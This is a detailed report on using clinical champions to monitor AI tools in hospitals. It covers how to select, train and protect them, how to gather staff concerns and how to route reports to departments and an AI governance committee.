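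| Profession | What they are well placed to notice | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | Diagnoses, notes and messages that follow the AI too closely | Often off the ward, and more likely to have helped choose the tool |
| Nurses | Alerts that staff clear unread, workarounds, low scores taken as an all-clear | May hesitate to report how a senior doctor uses a tool |
| Pharmacists | Wrong medicines and doses, across several wards | See the order more often than the conversation behind it |
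| Trainees | Everyday use, including at night and on personal phones | Move on within months and depend on seniors for references |

The champion for a sepsis alert that nurses answer should be a nurse, even if a physician owns the tool. The champion for an AI scribe should be someone who signs its notes. If nurses and physicians both use a tool, it is better to have one champion from each profession than two from the same one.

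Junior staff can do more than their rank suggests. Pettersen and colleagues describe a US health system that used more than 150 newly qualified nurses as "super users" for a new records system. Labour costs were 31.8% lower with this arrangement, and colleagues who had been sceptical at first were satisfied with the help. But telling a consultant he has misread a score is much harder than showing him where to click, so a trainee champion will usually need a senior partner who can take over that conversation.

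### Volunteers or appointees

Volunteers are generally better at gaining colleagues' support. In another records-system study in the same review, staff found that volunteer super users prepared well, explained the reasons for each step and shared what they knew. Appointed super users answered questions when asked, but lost patience and lost track of the people they had trained. Marc Perkins-Carillo, chief nursing informatics officer at Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida, told Becker's Hospital Review that self-selected champions are more likely to stay engaged than those appointed by leadership.

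Bonawitz, Wetmore and colleagues (2020), in *Champions in context*, interviewed 78 people at 11 US maternity hospitals that were trying to offer long-acting contraception straight after birth, and found the same pattern. At every successful hospital, the champion had taken on the work by choice. At the one hospital where the service never became routine, department leaders had assigned it to a physician who said it wasn't her top priority. Two colleagues would have led the project but didn't want to intrude on her role. This is only one failure, and she also faced a chief medical officer who doubted the safety of part of the service.

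The study linked six traits to success: influence, a sense of ownership, presence on the unit, persuasiveness, grit and a leadership style that involves others. Some champions succeeded without all six, and having all six did not guarantee success. Presence on the unit matters at least as much for reporting problems as for promoting a service. Influence helps a champion get an answer from a busy department head. Persuasiveness is less clearly an advantage, since a very persuasive champion might talk a worried nurse out of her concern.

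In the records-system study, appointed super users spoke neutrally about the system, while volunteers presented it in a positive light. This is a reason to appoint champions, because neutrality is useful in reporting on a tool, even if it's a weakness in promoting one. A hospital could get some of the advantages of both appointees and volunteers by advertising for clinicians to look for faults in a tool, since those who volunteer for that will probably differ from those who volunteer to demonstrate it.

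### Enthusiasts or sceptics

Corewell Health deliberately recruits some sceptics. Daniel Smith, its vice president of medical informatics, told Becker's that he looks for influential people in each department, including those who resist change, because winning them over as advocates is especially useful. That makes sense for adoption, but it may weaken reporting. The department could lose its best critic, because a resister who has publicly changed sides has a new position to defend.

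A strong argument for choosing enthusiasts as champions is that they use the tool most and so see most of its faults. Some evidence for this comes from Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels that built an AI assistant to answer questions about patients' records and help write notes. In *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025) reported a one-month pilot with 28 senior physicians, whom they describe as volunteers with some enthusiasm for technology. These physicians gave 22 negative ratings on 815 answers, or one for every 37. After the hospital opened the assistant to all its physicians, nurses and students, users gave 100 negative ratings across 20,225 messages in five months, or about one for every 200.

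The volunteers complained roughly five times as often, and some of their complaints were detailed. One physician went through a bleeding-risk score letter by letter and showed where the assistant had misapplied it. Another noticed that the assistant seemed to have imaging reports but no pathology. Enthusiasm can't explain the whole difference, because the pilot also had more technical trouble in its first week and its participants knew the hospital was studying them.

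Heavy users can miss problems, though. Five of the 28 physicians tried the assistant and then stopped using it. A champion who uses it every day may not know why they stopped, and may no longer notice faults that she has learned to work around. The best reporting champion is probably a regular user who never had to promote the tool to anyone.

### What two champion groups did

AdventHealth brings in champions only after testing a new tool. Staff first try it internally, and then clinical informaticists, who specialise in health software, stress-test it for safety and usability. Once the tests show that the tool works, local leaders nominate physicians, nurses and advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners, as champions. The tool then goes to early adopters and finally to the whole health system. AdventHealth's Philip Wu told Becker's that champions "expect a workable tool that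 delivers results early on".

This order keeps champions from wasting their colleagues' goodwill on a broken tool. But they receive the tool after specialists have declared it sound, which makes faults more awkward to report. Wu said champions' feedback on the patient-message tool also reduced mental effort and sped up replies, and that a similar process improved tools for nurses' shift handovers. He gave no figures and didn't describe any specific fault the champions had found.

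Saint-Luc already had a network of physician "EHR champions" (for electronic health records) across several specialties, and it involved them in the AI assistant project from the start. They helped decide what the assistant should do and tested its interface. Before launch, they attended a one-hour demonstration in a test environment. Griot and colleagues say the demonstration revealed possible limitations, which they don't list, and shaped the final changes.

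The network's current job is a more useful example to follow. When the hospital wants to change the assistant or replace its language model, the champions try the new version in real clinical work for a fixed period, which is longer for bigger changes. The hospital then releases it to everyone or rejects it based on their feedback. Few champions have this much say over a tool. However, these champions also helped design the assistant, so they are partly judging their own work. Griot and colleagues don't report how many versions the champions have turned down, and they describe a network of physicians, although nurses and students use the assistant too.

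### When the promoter is also the reporter

A person chosen to promote a tool has reasons not to report its faults. *Understanding the Role of Clinical Champions* describes overcoming resistance as part of a champion's usual job. One champion in the maternity study said that the department chair's support helped her to "squash any sort of negativity about it". National guidelines recommend the service she was promoting, so this may have helped patients. But a champion who does the same for an AI tool may suppress a nurse's report that its score was wrong about three patients that week.

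In one study that Pettersen and colleagues reviewed, some staff saw champions as uncritical promoters and felt that the hospital was forcing the technology on them. Staff who see a champion this way are unlikely to tell her their doubts, so she may hear very few of them, even if she would have passed them all on.

Payments from vendors make the conflict worse. A vendor may pay a physician to give talks, sit on an advisory board or help with a study, and a start-up may offer shares. In the United States, the federal Open Payments database lists payments to physicians and some other clinicians from makers of drugs and medical devices. A company that sells only an unregulated scribe doesn't have to report its payments, so a hospital that relies on the database could miss those made to its champion.

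Career credit can matter as much as money and rarely appears on a disclosure form. Suppose a physician led the launch of an AI scribe and has since written a paper about it, spoken at two conferences and listed the project in her promotion application. A report that the scribe omits patients' symptoms threatens all of this, and few promotion committees give credit for finding faults.

Friendship with the project team is a less obvious reason that faults go unreported. After six months of weekly meetings, a champion may know the technical owner well enough to mention a fault over coffee. The owner fixes it that afternoon, and the patients benefit. But if nobody records the fault, the AI governance committee can't see that it was the fourth that month. Nobody seems to have measured how many AI problems champions hold back or settle privately for any of these reasons.

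The cleanest remedy is to have one person promote the tool and another report on it, which fits the wider case for keeping deployment and governance teams separate. This takes more staff, and colleagues may come to see the person who reports as someone who always complains. A clinic with four doctors may not have two people to spare, but it could exchange champions with a neighbouring clinic, so that each champion reports on the tool the other launched.

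Pairing an enthusiast with a sceptic keeps the knowledge of a heavy user and adds someone with no stake in the launch. The French surgical trial shows that pairs of champions can work together for two years, although it paired them by profession rather than attitude. Each champion should be able to file a report alone, because requiring both to agree would let the enthusiast block the sceptic's reports.

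Disclosure takes little effort and is worth requiring every year. The form should cover payments, shares, research funding, publications about the tool and any part in choosing it. The hospital also needs a rule for acting on what is disclosed, and a sensible one is that anyone who takes money from a vendor does not serve as the reporting champion for that vendor's tools. The hospital can also change the career incentive by counting a confirmed fault that a champion reports as safety work in appraisals and promotions.

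Rotating champions limits how attached they can become to a tool or its team. It also means losing the experience they have gained, which is one reason to decide the length of a term and the number of champions together.

### How many champions, and for how long

A champion for each tool gets to know that tool well and can compare how different wards use it. A champion for each unit knows the people and the daily routine, and covers every tool they use. Choosing champions by unit is usually better, because a nurse with an odd result can ask someone without first working out which product caused it. Staff in the technology studies also found it useful to have champions in every department. When only one group uses a tool, such as a mammogram reader, the same person can be champion for both the unit and the tool. Elsewhere, the unit champion can take technical questions to the tool's clinical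 owner.

One champion per unit is rarely enough. In this invented example, a ward runs a day shift and a night shift seven days a week, which makes 14 shifts, and each champion works three of them. One champion is present for 3 of the 14, or 21%. If n champions have independent rosters, the expected share of shifts with at least one of them present is:

coverage = 1 − (11/14)ⁿ

Without coordinated rosters, three champions cover about 51% of shifts, six cover about 76%, and it takes 13 to cover more than 95%. With staggered rosters, five champions working three shifts each can cover all 14 shifts.

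Full coverage with five people leaves only one spare shift. If each champion is away for six weeks a year, at least one will be missing in nearly half of all weeks, and average coverage will be about 89%, which is still good. Coverage is much worse when rosters overlap heavily. If all the champions work weekday day shifts, they can cover at most 5 of the 14 shifts in a week (36%), however many the hospital appoints. A group of senior physicians could easily have rosters like this, and would see little of what happens at night.

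A champion can report problems she didn't see, because colleagues can tell her about them the next day. But people forget details, and they forget small annoyances first.

No study has compared lengths of term for champions. Time at the hospital seems to help, since many of the influential champions in the maternity study had trained or worked there for years. A new champion needs some months to learn the tools and earn colleagues' trust, but after several years in the role she may have stopped noticing what is odd about the tools. The French champions served through a two-year programme, and 18 months to two years is a reasonable starting point. Terms should overlap, so that a ward never loses all its experienced champions at once and one resignation doesn't stop feedback from reaching the committee. Trainees will need shorter terms that fit their placements.

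### What to teach them

Hospitals have no proven syllabus for training champions. Jolliffe, Lannin and colleagues (2025), in *Training and education provided to local change champions within implementation trials*, found that 12 of 15 trials gave champions specific training, but most described it poorly. Only two trials covered how to change behaviour or organisations, and none reported using principles of adult learning, such as building on what learners already know. A newer review of 41 articles, *Implementing collaborative practices in healthcare settings using champions*, also found that descriptions of champions' training and duties were sparse and vague.

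Longer training is not obviously better. In one trial that Jolliffe and colleagues reviewed, 46 Veterans Affairs medical centres prepared staff to improve care for dying patients. Half the centres used an 80-minute teleconference, and the other half sent staff to a two-day workshop that trained them as champions. Care did not differ significantly between the groups (odds ratio 1.18, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.89).

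Another trial tested ways to improve prescribing for people with diabetes at US community clinics, all of which named champions. Clinics that received only a toolkit and annual webinars raised statin prescribing by 5% more than comparison clinics. For clinics that also had two days of in-person training, the figure was 6%, and those with training and visits from a specialist showed no clear gain. Bunce, Gruß and colleagues (2020) studied this trial in *Lessons learned about the effective operationalization of champions as an implementation strategy* and noted that researchers have reported little about how best to set up the champion role in different settings.

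A half-day course is therefore a defensible start for AI champions, if much of it is practice. It could cover:

1. **The unit's tools.** Champions get a list of every AI tool in use there, including those inside larger products, with the patients and purposes that the committee has approved.
2. **Reading the output.** They work through local cases to learn what a 2% risk means and what a "normal" result can't rule out.
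3. **How tools and people go wrong.** They edit AI drafts that contain planted errors and omissions, then count what they missed. Most will miss something, as physicians did in the MedStar simulation, and will find automation bias easier to recognise afterwards.
4. **Asking colleagues.** In role play, they ask a senior doctor when he last overruled the tool, without making it sound like an accusation.
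5. **Writing a report.** They practise telling a near miss from a nuisance, and record what the tool showed, what staff did and what happened to the patient.
6. **The limits of the job.** Champions don't investigate colleagues or repair software, and they need to know whom to phone if a patient is in danger now.

In the French trial, champions from different hospitals met for three one-day sessions, eight months apart, and practised leading reviews. AI champions will need refreshers too, particularly after an update changes what a tool does. Each refresher can start with problems the champions have found since the last one.

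### Protected time

Champions often do the work in their own time. None of the champions in the maternity study had dedicated hours for it. Many worked nights and weekends, and many let colleagues phone them at any hour. Of the 23 technology studies, only one reported extra pay for champions and only one reported dedicated time, although others may have provided these without reporting it.

Nine of the 11 maternity hospitals still made the new service a lasting routine, but their champions were working towards a goal on a project they cared about. Watching for problems with an AI tool has no end point, and in a good month a champion may have little to show for it. If the ward is short-staffed, asking colleagues about a sepsis score will be one of the first things a champion drops. Perkins-Carillo made a similar point to Becker's, saying that coaching peers "is real work" and can add to a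 clinician's load.

The French trial gives a rough minimum for the time a champion needs. Each pair of champions held an average of seven 54-minute meetings over two years, and most champions attended all three training days. That comes to about 30 hours per champion, not counting work on the log and the improvement plan. An AI champion who talks to colleagues every week, checks a few records and writes up what she finds will need more. Two hours a week is a plausible first guess. The five champions in the coverage example would then need 10 hours a week in total, or about a quarter of a full-time post.

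Santos and colleagues found no reports of harm from using champions, but warned that the role may have opportunity costs, and those 10 hours do come out of patient care. A hospital with little AI in use might start with one hour a week and see how much feedback the champions bring. The roster should show the champions' hours, and the manager who writes it should know who the champions are. Pettersen and colleagues describe a four-week trial of an electronic bedside chart in which six of the eight nurses trained as super users had to leave the ward for other work.

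## Collecting concerns from clinicians at the point of care

Champions rely on colleagues to tell them about most problems with an AI tool, but hospital staff leave many problems unreported.

### How much goes unreported

The best recent US figures come from the Office of Inspector General (OIG) at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). OIG had identified 299 harm events among 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018 and were on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. It asked hospitals about 266 of these events, and 154 hospitals replied in 2023, according to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025). Hospitals had no record of 49% of the events in their incident reporting or other surveillance systems. They investigated few of the events they did capture and made improvements after even fewer, according to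 HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. The trade site TechTarget reports that OIG put the missed share at 86% in 2012, although that study counted only incident reports.

Most of the missed events followed surgery or another procedure, and nothing links them to AI. Nobody seems to have made a similar count for AI tools, and the closest evidence concerns ordinary medical record software. Schwappach, Hautz and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, surveyed Swiss physicians, 398 of whom had seen the software put a patient at risk in the previous four weeks. Half (49.7%) of those 398 used none of the formal channels, which were the incident system, the IT department and the vendor. About 18% told nobody. Fewer than one in ten of the physicians who received the survey completed it, so the true figures could be quite different.

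Physicians formally reported 70.5% of crashes and other reliability problems but only 29.7% of usability problems, perhaps because users blame themselves when a screen confuses them. Misreading a risk score is more like a usability problem than a crash, so hospitals will probably hear about only a minority of misreadings through formal channels.

### Why staff stay silent, and what a peer could change

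Staff can't report an AI problem if they don't recognise it as one. In the OIG study, hospital staff explained 46% of the missed events as known complications or side effects, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. Schwappach and colleagues note that when a badly designed screen leads to a wrong dose, staff tend to report it as a medication error. With AI, staff may not know what counts as an adverse event. "We need to define what an AI adverse event is," one radiologist told Chow, Lee and Wu for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (2025).

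*AI for Diagnostics Tops ECRI's Patient Safety Challenge List* (Healthcare Innovation, 2026) reports that ECRI, the patient safety organisation, recommends documenting when staff used AI in a diagnosis and how it affected their thinking. Along with a list of the ward's tools, these records would help a champion judge whether AI contributed to an event. A champion would plausibly spot AI's role more often than her colleagues, but no study has tested this.

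Long forms also put people off. ECRI partly blames overly complex reporting systems for under-reporting, according to TechTarget's *ECRI* (2026). The review *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care* includes studies in which nurses struggled with complicated paperwork or disagreed about which errors to report. Participants in the pilot survey *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* said that reporting faulty AI tools has to be simple for people who are very short of time.

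A champion could listen to a clinician's two-minute account and type the report herself, but this would shift the work to her. Ten reports a week at 15 minutes each would take two and a half hours, more than the two hours a week suggested earlier for the whole job.

Fear of blame is harder to remove. ECRI's 2026 list of patient safety concerns ranks AI in diagnosis first, failure to recognise and report harm fifth, and a culture of blame eighth. In *AI use in diagnostic care, rural care access*, ECRI's chief medical officer, Dheerendra Kommala, warned that when frontline clinicians don't feel psychologically safe reporting concerns, "early warning signs of risk can be overlooked". Senior colleagues had advised some nurses in the review that there was no need to report an error, and one Swiss physician described a "culture of silence" about the hospital's record system.

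The Swiss survey also has the best evidence that a trusted peer might help. Physicians were more likely to tell colleagues about an incident (41.0%) than to tell supervisors (34.7%) or use the incident reporting system (32.2%). But the gap is small, and those colleagues had no duty to pass anything on. People may be more careful about what they say to a champion whose job is to pass concerns on, so it remains conjecture that champions would reduce fear.

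Finally, people stop reporting when nothing comes of their reports. A Swiss physician had reported a problem to both the incident system and the software's support team, but "no response or improvement followed". A radiologist told Chow and colleagues that users need regular updates on what their feedback achieved, "otherwise it just fades off". ECRI's *Creating a culture of safety in healthcare* warns that leaders also lose trust when they dismiss frontline observations or answer them with bureaucracy.

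A champion can bring an answer back in person, but only if someone gives her one. If no one does, her colleagues will probably stop talking to her too. The lack of answers is the barrier she can do least about on her own.

### Asking, watching and following up the logs

Many wards hold a huddle, a short meeting about safety and the day's work, often at the start of a shift. Adding a question about AI takes everyone about a minute. Asking "Did the sepsis score look wrong for anyone yesterday?" will bring up odd outputs and broken data feeds, but not misreadings, because the person who misread the score thinks it was fine. A better question for finding misreadings is "Did anyone do something sooner, later or not at all because of the score?"

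It also helps to ask clinicians about what went well. *Experience of learning from everyday work in daily safety huddles* (Wahl, Stenmarker and Ros, 2022) describes a Swedish neonatal unit whose huddles cover successes as well as problems. A nurse who is pleased that a low score saved her a call to the doctor will readily say so, and she may be describing a use that the committee never approved.

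The evidence for huddles is encouraging but weak. *Feasibility and implementation of a daily safety brief at a children's hospital-in-a-hospital* cites a review of 24 studies with generally positive results, but most of the studies compared units before and after with no control group. Huddles also miss concerns from people who aren't there, often doctors and the night shift, and concerns that staff won't raise in front of their manager. Lee, Dahinten and colleagues (2023), in *A Safety Huddle Intervention in In-Patient Surgical Units*, started from the observation that nurses often hesitate to speak up even when patients may be at risk. A written checklist can help teams keep asking the question after the first few weeks. *Patient safety culture assessment before and after safety huddle implementation* describes a checklist that teams also used to give staff monthly feedback on the problems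 they had raised.

Watching a colleague use the tool reveals habits that she wouldn't think to mention, such as clearing alerts unread. The champion can sit beside her for 20 minutes and ask her to say aloud what each output means. This barely burdens the colleague beyond some awkwardness, but it takes a good part of the champion's weekly hours. It also misses rare events. If staff misread one output in 50 and the champion watches ten, the chance of seeing a misreading is only about 18%, and people are more careful when someone is watching. Researchers have long used observation to study record software. *Human Factors and Organizational Issues in Health Informatics* mentions ethnographic work that relates records to diagnostic error, but there is little evidence of how well clinicians can observe their own colleagues.

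Champions can use usage logs to decide whom to ask. The best precedent is from ordinary electronic prescribing at a New York health system. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes software that searches the order log for signs of a slip, such as a clinician cancelling an order within minutes and placing it again with a different dose. While the team is testing a new measure, the software runs the search every 30 minutes and emails the research staff, who phone the clinician while the memory is fresh. The staff stress that the call is a safe place to discuss errors, and they avoid leading questions. The team learns from the calls whether there was an error and why it happened, and uses false alarms to improve the search.

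For an AI tool, the trigger could be a score opened on a ward where the committee hasn't approved it, a draft message sent three seconds after it appeared, or clinicians no longer using the tool. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* describes a hypothetical case in which emergency physicians find a triage tool useless and ignore it, so neither they nor the manufacturer ever files a report. A champion could see from a log that they had stopped using it and ask them why.

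The interview may take a clinician only five minutes, but a data specialist has to build the search. Someone also has to limit the number of calls, because in one year clinicians at the New York system cancelled more than 1,000 orders a day within 30 minutes of placing them. The method also can't detect a misreading that leaves no record, such as when a clinician glances at a score on the ward list and misreads it.

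Logs are much less useful without interviews. In *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, a Korean emergency department's database recorded that doctors overrode drug alerts but not why, so the researchers couldn't tell which overrides were appropriate. A champion who calls a clinician about a log entry should start by saying what she has seen and who else can see it, or the call will feel like surveillance.

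### Buttons, inboxes and incident reports

Most users don't click thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, even though a rating takes only one click. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI assistant inside the electronic records of an academic medical centre. Between September 2025 and April 2026, clinicians rated 1,196 of 74,729 interactions, or 1.6%. Resident physicians, who are still in specialist training, used the assistant often but rarely rated it, while nurses rated it much more often. Problems on a shift staffed mainly by residents could therefore go unreported.

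A thumbs-down is also a poor measure of error, because users may reject a correct answer whose style or format doesn't suit them. About 39% of the ratings in the last 19 weeks were negative, but it is very unlikely that 39% of all the assistant's answers were wrong. Rejections also partly depend on who is asking. When the researchers predicted rejections from the wording of the query alone, their model had an AUC of 0.618, which rose to 0.719 when they added the user's profession and department and which language model had answered.

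Suppose a ward gets 500 answers a month from such an assistant, and five of them contain a dangerous error. If staff rate those five at the same 1.6% rate as other answers, the chance that at least one gets a rating is 1 − 0.984⁵, or about 8%. If they rate dangerous answers ten times as often, the chance rises to 58%, but they would have to notice the errors to do that.

Radiologists have similar buttons for agreeing or disagreeing with an AI reading. One radiologist told Chow and colleagues that some users click and some don't, and that they click more often on errors than on normal results. Another objected that having to click for every case defeats the purpose of a tool meant to save time. Buttons, particularly those with a comment box, are worth having because they take so little effort. A champion can follow up each thumbs-down from her ward, but the number of thumbs-downs is not very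 informative.

An issues inbox feeds the issue repository, the central log for AI concerns that fall short of a safety event. Staff can report a concern in a few minutes by email or a short web form, which suits the usability problems that Swiss physicians seldom reported formally. Some radiology departments use a QR code that opens a form for the local AI leads, or a folder in the imaging system where radiologists can save odd cases. The leads have time in their job plans to review these cases, explain to users what causes the software to make mistakes, and tell the vendor. An inbox is worse than none if nobody has time set aside to review it, because a report of real danger could sit there unread. Even a well-staffed inbox will miss problems that nobody has recognised or that staff are too busy to write down.

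The safety reporting system has the longest form and often causes staff the most worry, but it lets the safety department investigate and gives the hospital a lasting record of harm and near misses. It misses events below the hospital's reporting threshold. Several hospitals in the OIG study required reports only for harm that led to serious injury or death, so a misread score that delayed a review by two hours would not have qualified. Reports of AI problems also get lost among reports of falls, delays and wrong doses if the form has nowhere to mention AI.

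Staff won't remember four different routes. A workable rule is to use the safety reporting system if a patient was harmed or nearly harmed, send anything else to the inbox, and go to the champion when in doubt.

### What users found in two deployed tools

Published accounts of two AI tools show what clinicians raise when someone asks them, and what developers do about it.

Hyperscribe, from the software company Canvas Medical, turns the conversation during a patient's visit into structured entries in their record. Clinicians at medical practices could type comments during or after the visit. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) sorted 107 comments from September to December 2025 into five themes, with some comments in more than one.

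| Theme | Comments | Example | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or incomplete entries | 42 | A treatment plan of one sentence | Reworked how the software detects what to record |
| Praise | 26 | Better capture of medicines and allergies | Nothing |
| Controls and workflow | 22 | No way to stop a paused recording without resuming it | New play, pause and stop buttons |
| Too much or too little detail | 18 | A plan that read like a transcript | Let users specify the structure they prefer |
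| Words given to the wrong speaker | 8 | A father's psychiatric problems recorded as the patient's | Clearer instructions to the model, and a new speech-to-text provider |

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that engaged early adopters are probably over-represented. They also count comments rather than commenters, so a few keen users may have written most of the comments.

The share of comments that reported errors fell from 78.6% in September to 30.0% in December. This doesn't show that errors became rarer, because it is a share of comments rather than of visits, and annoyed users may have stopped writing. Comments about wrong speakers fell to two after the fix, which is better evidence of improvement because the drop followed a specific change. Canvas funded the study, and Canvas staff led it.

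The company also tested seven versions of Hyperscribe on 823 cases, using scoring criteria that 20 clinicians had written in a separate exercise. The median score stayed at about 84% through the first four versions and rose to about 95% only with the switch to newer language models. The new models probably improved the notes more than the software fixes did. But tests of finished notes could not have revealed the problem with the pause button, which only users could report.

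In seven cases, the company's investigation ended in "customer education" because the software had worked as designed but the clinician had expected something else. A developer may consider such a comment closed, but a champion should ask who else on the ward has the same expectation. The company's example of a problem that needed longer research was more alarming, because one patient's data had contaminated another's for no clear reason. In a hospital, a comment like that should go into the safety reporting system the same day.

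The innovation institute at Duke University's health system in North Carolina built Scout, a tool that searches and summarises patient records. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,635 users and 80,465 tasks over 11 months. In April 2026, clinicians evaluating a task for writing discharge summaries noticed that the model sometimes misinterpreted doses described in words and then added them up wrongly. The results looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how clinicians write such notes could spot the mistake.

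The team changed the task so that it copied medication wording exactly and did no dose calculations. By June, the team had added the same rule to Scout's general instructions, which protected every user. No wrong dose had reached a patient's chart. Yeh and colleagues don't say how many clinicians took part in the evaluation, and they had no complete record of incidents, so the rate of such faults is unknown.

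Duke had other sources of feedback. The first 213 users outside a trial of the tool, including 23 nurses, had access so that they could comment on it. In a May 2026 survey, 100 users rated Scout's quality 4 out of 5 on average, and 93% of the 84 substantive comments described saving time. Clinicians found the dose errors because they were checking the summaries for accuracy, which a satisfaction survey doesn't require.

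As use grew, the team received too many informal messages about faults to sort quickly, so it added an error-reporting form inside Scout. By August, users had also saved 752 of their own instructions for reuse, only two of which were approved for use across the health system. A champion there could ask colleagues which saved instructions they rely on and whether they still check the answers.

### Retaliation and anonymous reports

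A champion may have to report that a department head's favourite tool is failing, and a nurse may have to admit that she misread its output. Both need to know that they won't suffer for speaking up.

The law only partly protects clinicians who raise concerns. In the United States, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 forbids healthcare providers to punish an employee for reporting information in good faith to a Patient Safety Organization, or to the provider with the intention that the provider pass it on to one. This protection may well not cover a remark to a champion about a confusing score. The EU's AI Act extends whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act, but a nurse who says that colleagues misread a score is rarely alleging a breach.

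ECRI recommends a "just culture", which separates honest mistakes from reckless conduct, and wants staff to speak up about problems with AI. A hospital could promise in writing not to discipline staff or mark them down in appraisals for reporting a problem in good faith, including their own misreadings. Retaliation is often minor, such as extra weekend shifts, so the champion also needs someone outside her department to complain to.

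Anonymity may bring in more reports. Schwappach and colleagues think physicians were more willing to describe incidents because their employers couldn't identify them. But nobody can ask an anonymous reporter what the screen showed or whether the same problem has happened before.

Reporting through an intermediary is a compromise between named and anonymous reporting. *Large-scale observational study of AI-based patient and surgical material verification system* describes this practice at Tsukazaki Hospital in Japan, where staff tell their department head about an incident and the head records it without the reporter's name. The protection is limited because anyone involved in an actual error must still submit a written report to the safety committee. A champion could do the same job and might be easier to approach because she isn't the reporter's boss, though no one has compared the two.

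The champion shouldn't promise more confidentiality than the hospital can provide. AI tools often log who opened which patient's record and when, so a report with a patient's number and a time can identify everyone involved even if it names nobody. Patient details should go only into the safety reporting system. Entries in the issue repository need only the tool, the ward and the pattern of the problem. Before she listens to a concern, the champion must also explain that she will have to act if a patient is in danger.

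### A short record form

A report that "the AI was wrong" is of little use on its own. Seven fields are enough for someone who wasn't there to understand what happened, and a champion can fill them in in about five minutes. It is most important to record the output separately from how someone interpreted it, because software faults and misreadings need different remedies.

In this invented case, a surgical ward uses a deterioration score from 0 to 100. The AI governance committee approved it to prompt extra reviews, not to replace planned ones. At the morning huddle, the champion asks whether anyone delayed or skipped anything because of the score. A nurse coming off the night shift says she let one patient sleep because "he was only an 8". The champion takes her aside and asks what the plan had been, what the screen showed and what she would have done without a score. The nurse says she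 would have called the doctor to see him, as the day team had asked.

| Field | Champion's entry |
|---|---|
| Tool and version | Deterioration score; version not shown on screen, technical owner to confirm |
| Task | Deciding whether a doctor should carry out a planned 2 a.m. review, the night after bowel surgery |
| What the output said | 8 out of 100, "low risk", at 1:50 a.m.; latest vital signs in the record were from 10:10 p.m. |
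| How it was read | As showing that the patient was stable and didn't need the review |
| What was done | Nurse and doctor agreed to skip the review and let him sleep; no new vital signs until 6:30 a.m. |
| Effect on the patient | Fast pulse, low blood pressure and confusion at 6:30 a.m.; moved to intensive care with suspected sepsis; unknown whether a 2 a.m. review would have changed this |
| Whether it recurs | Nurse says a low score settles the question "most nights"; a second nurse recalls two other skipped reviews this month, with no known harm |

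The champion leaves out the nurse's and doctor's names and her own view that the score was out of date. She gives the two times so the technical owner can check whether it was. A screenshot would help, but Schwappach and colleagues warn that some vendors' contracts restrict sharing screenshots, so she asks the safety department before attaching one. Because a patient may have been harmed, she files the record in the safety reporting system that morning, and she lets the nurse know before she goes home.

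## Setting up reporting lines to the department and the governance committee

Both the ward manager and the AI governance committee could use the record from the surgical ward. The manager can tell tonight's staff that a low deterioration score doesn't replace a planned review, but she can't change the score and may not know that other wards skip reviews too. The committee can restrict use of the score across the whole hospital, but its next meeting may be weeks away, and probably none of its members works nights on that ward.

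Under dual reporting, a champion answers to her clinical department and also reports to the AI governance committee. Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of this arrangement for AI champions. The closest evidence comes from interviews about AI in radiology, hospitals' accounts of their own committees, and older roles in quality, infection control and digital safety.

### Why one line is not enough

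Many of the problems that champions are well placed to find are habits. A department manager is the best person to change them because she writes the roster, runs the handover and can correct a misunderstanding the same day. A charge nurse who asks about skipped reviews during a shift would probably achieve more than a committee memo.

The department may have reasons to keep a tool's faults to itself. Its head may have argued for the tool, found the money for it and told colleagues elsewhere how well it works. An expert interviewed for *Role-Differentiated AI Competencies and Curriculum Implications for Health Professions Education* pictured 30 clinical departments each saying "ours matters", and concluded that the hospital itself has to judge whether an algorithm is sound. The expert was talking about choosing tools, but a department will probably still favor its tool once it is in use.

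Penalties are another reason to hide problems. *Work Experiences Among Infection Control Link Nurses in ICUs* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 12 nurses at 12 hospitals in Chongqing, China. An infection control link nurse works on a ward and connects it with the hospital's infection control team, much as a champion does with the AI governance committee. One nurse objected to fines and lost points for poor test results: "instead of addressing them, you penalize those who find them". She said people might falsify results to avoid the penalty. If complaints about an AI tool count against a ward, its manager will be tempted to hide them too.

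Even a department with nothing to hide can deal with a problem without telling anyone else. *The 'Wild West' of Medicine* (Ganesh, Schiff and Anderson, 2025) reports a British radiologist's account of a stroke-detection tool that a hospital introduced without involving the staff, some of whom turned it off. That solved their problem, but a committee that relied on the department for news might have gone on believing the tool was in use.

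There are other faults that a department can't fix. According to the American Hospital Association, a nurse at Intermountain Health noted that housekeeping had turned over a room, and an AI summary reported that the care team had "cleaned the patient". A ward manager can warn her nurses about such summaries, but she can't correct the software or warn the health system's other hospitals.

The people who misuse an AI tool's output sometimes work in a different department from the people who run the tool. Another British radiologist told Ganesh and colleagues about cases in which the AI flagged a brain haemorrhage and a radiologist ruled it out, but the treating clinician still acted on the AI's result or questioned the radiologist's opinion. One physician insisted in the middle of the night on a second opinion from a neuroradiologist at another centre. The radiology manager has no authority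 over that physician, and the physician's own manager may never hear of the disagreement.

Reporting only to the committee would avoid these problems but would be slow. *Establishing a framework for development, prioritization, and assessment of artificial intelligence technology* describes a radiology AI board at a British teaching hospital that meets monthly. Suppose a committee meets every 30 days and wants papers a week beforehand. A concern that arises at a random time would then wait 7 to 37 days for discussion, or 22 on average. The surgical ward knows of three skipped reviews in a month, so it would probably skip about two more before the committee discussed the first.

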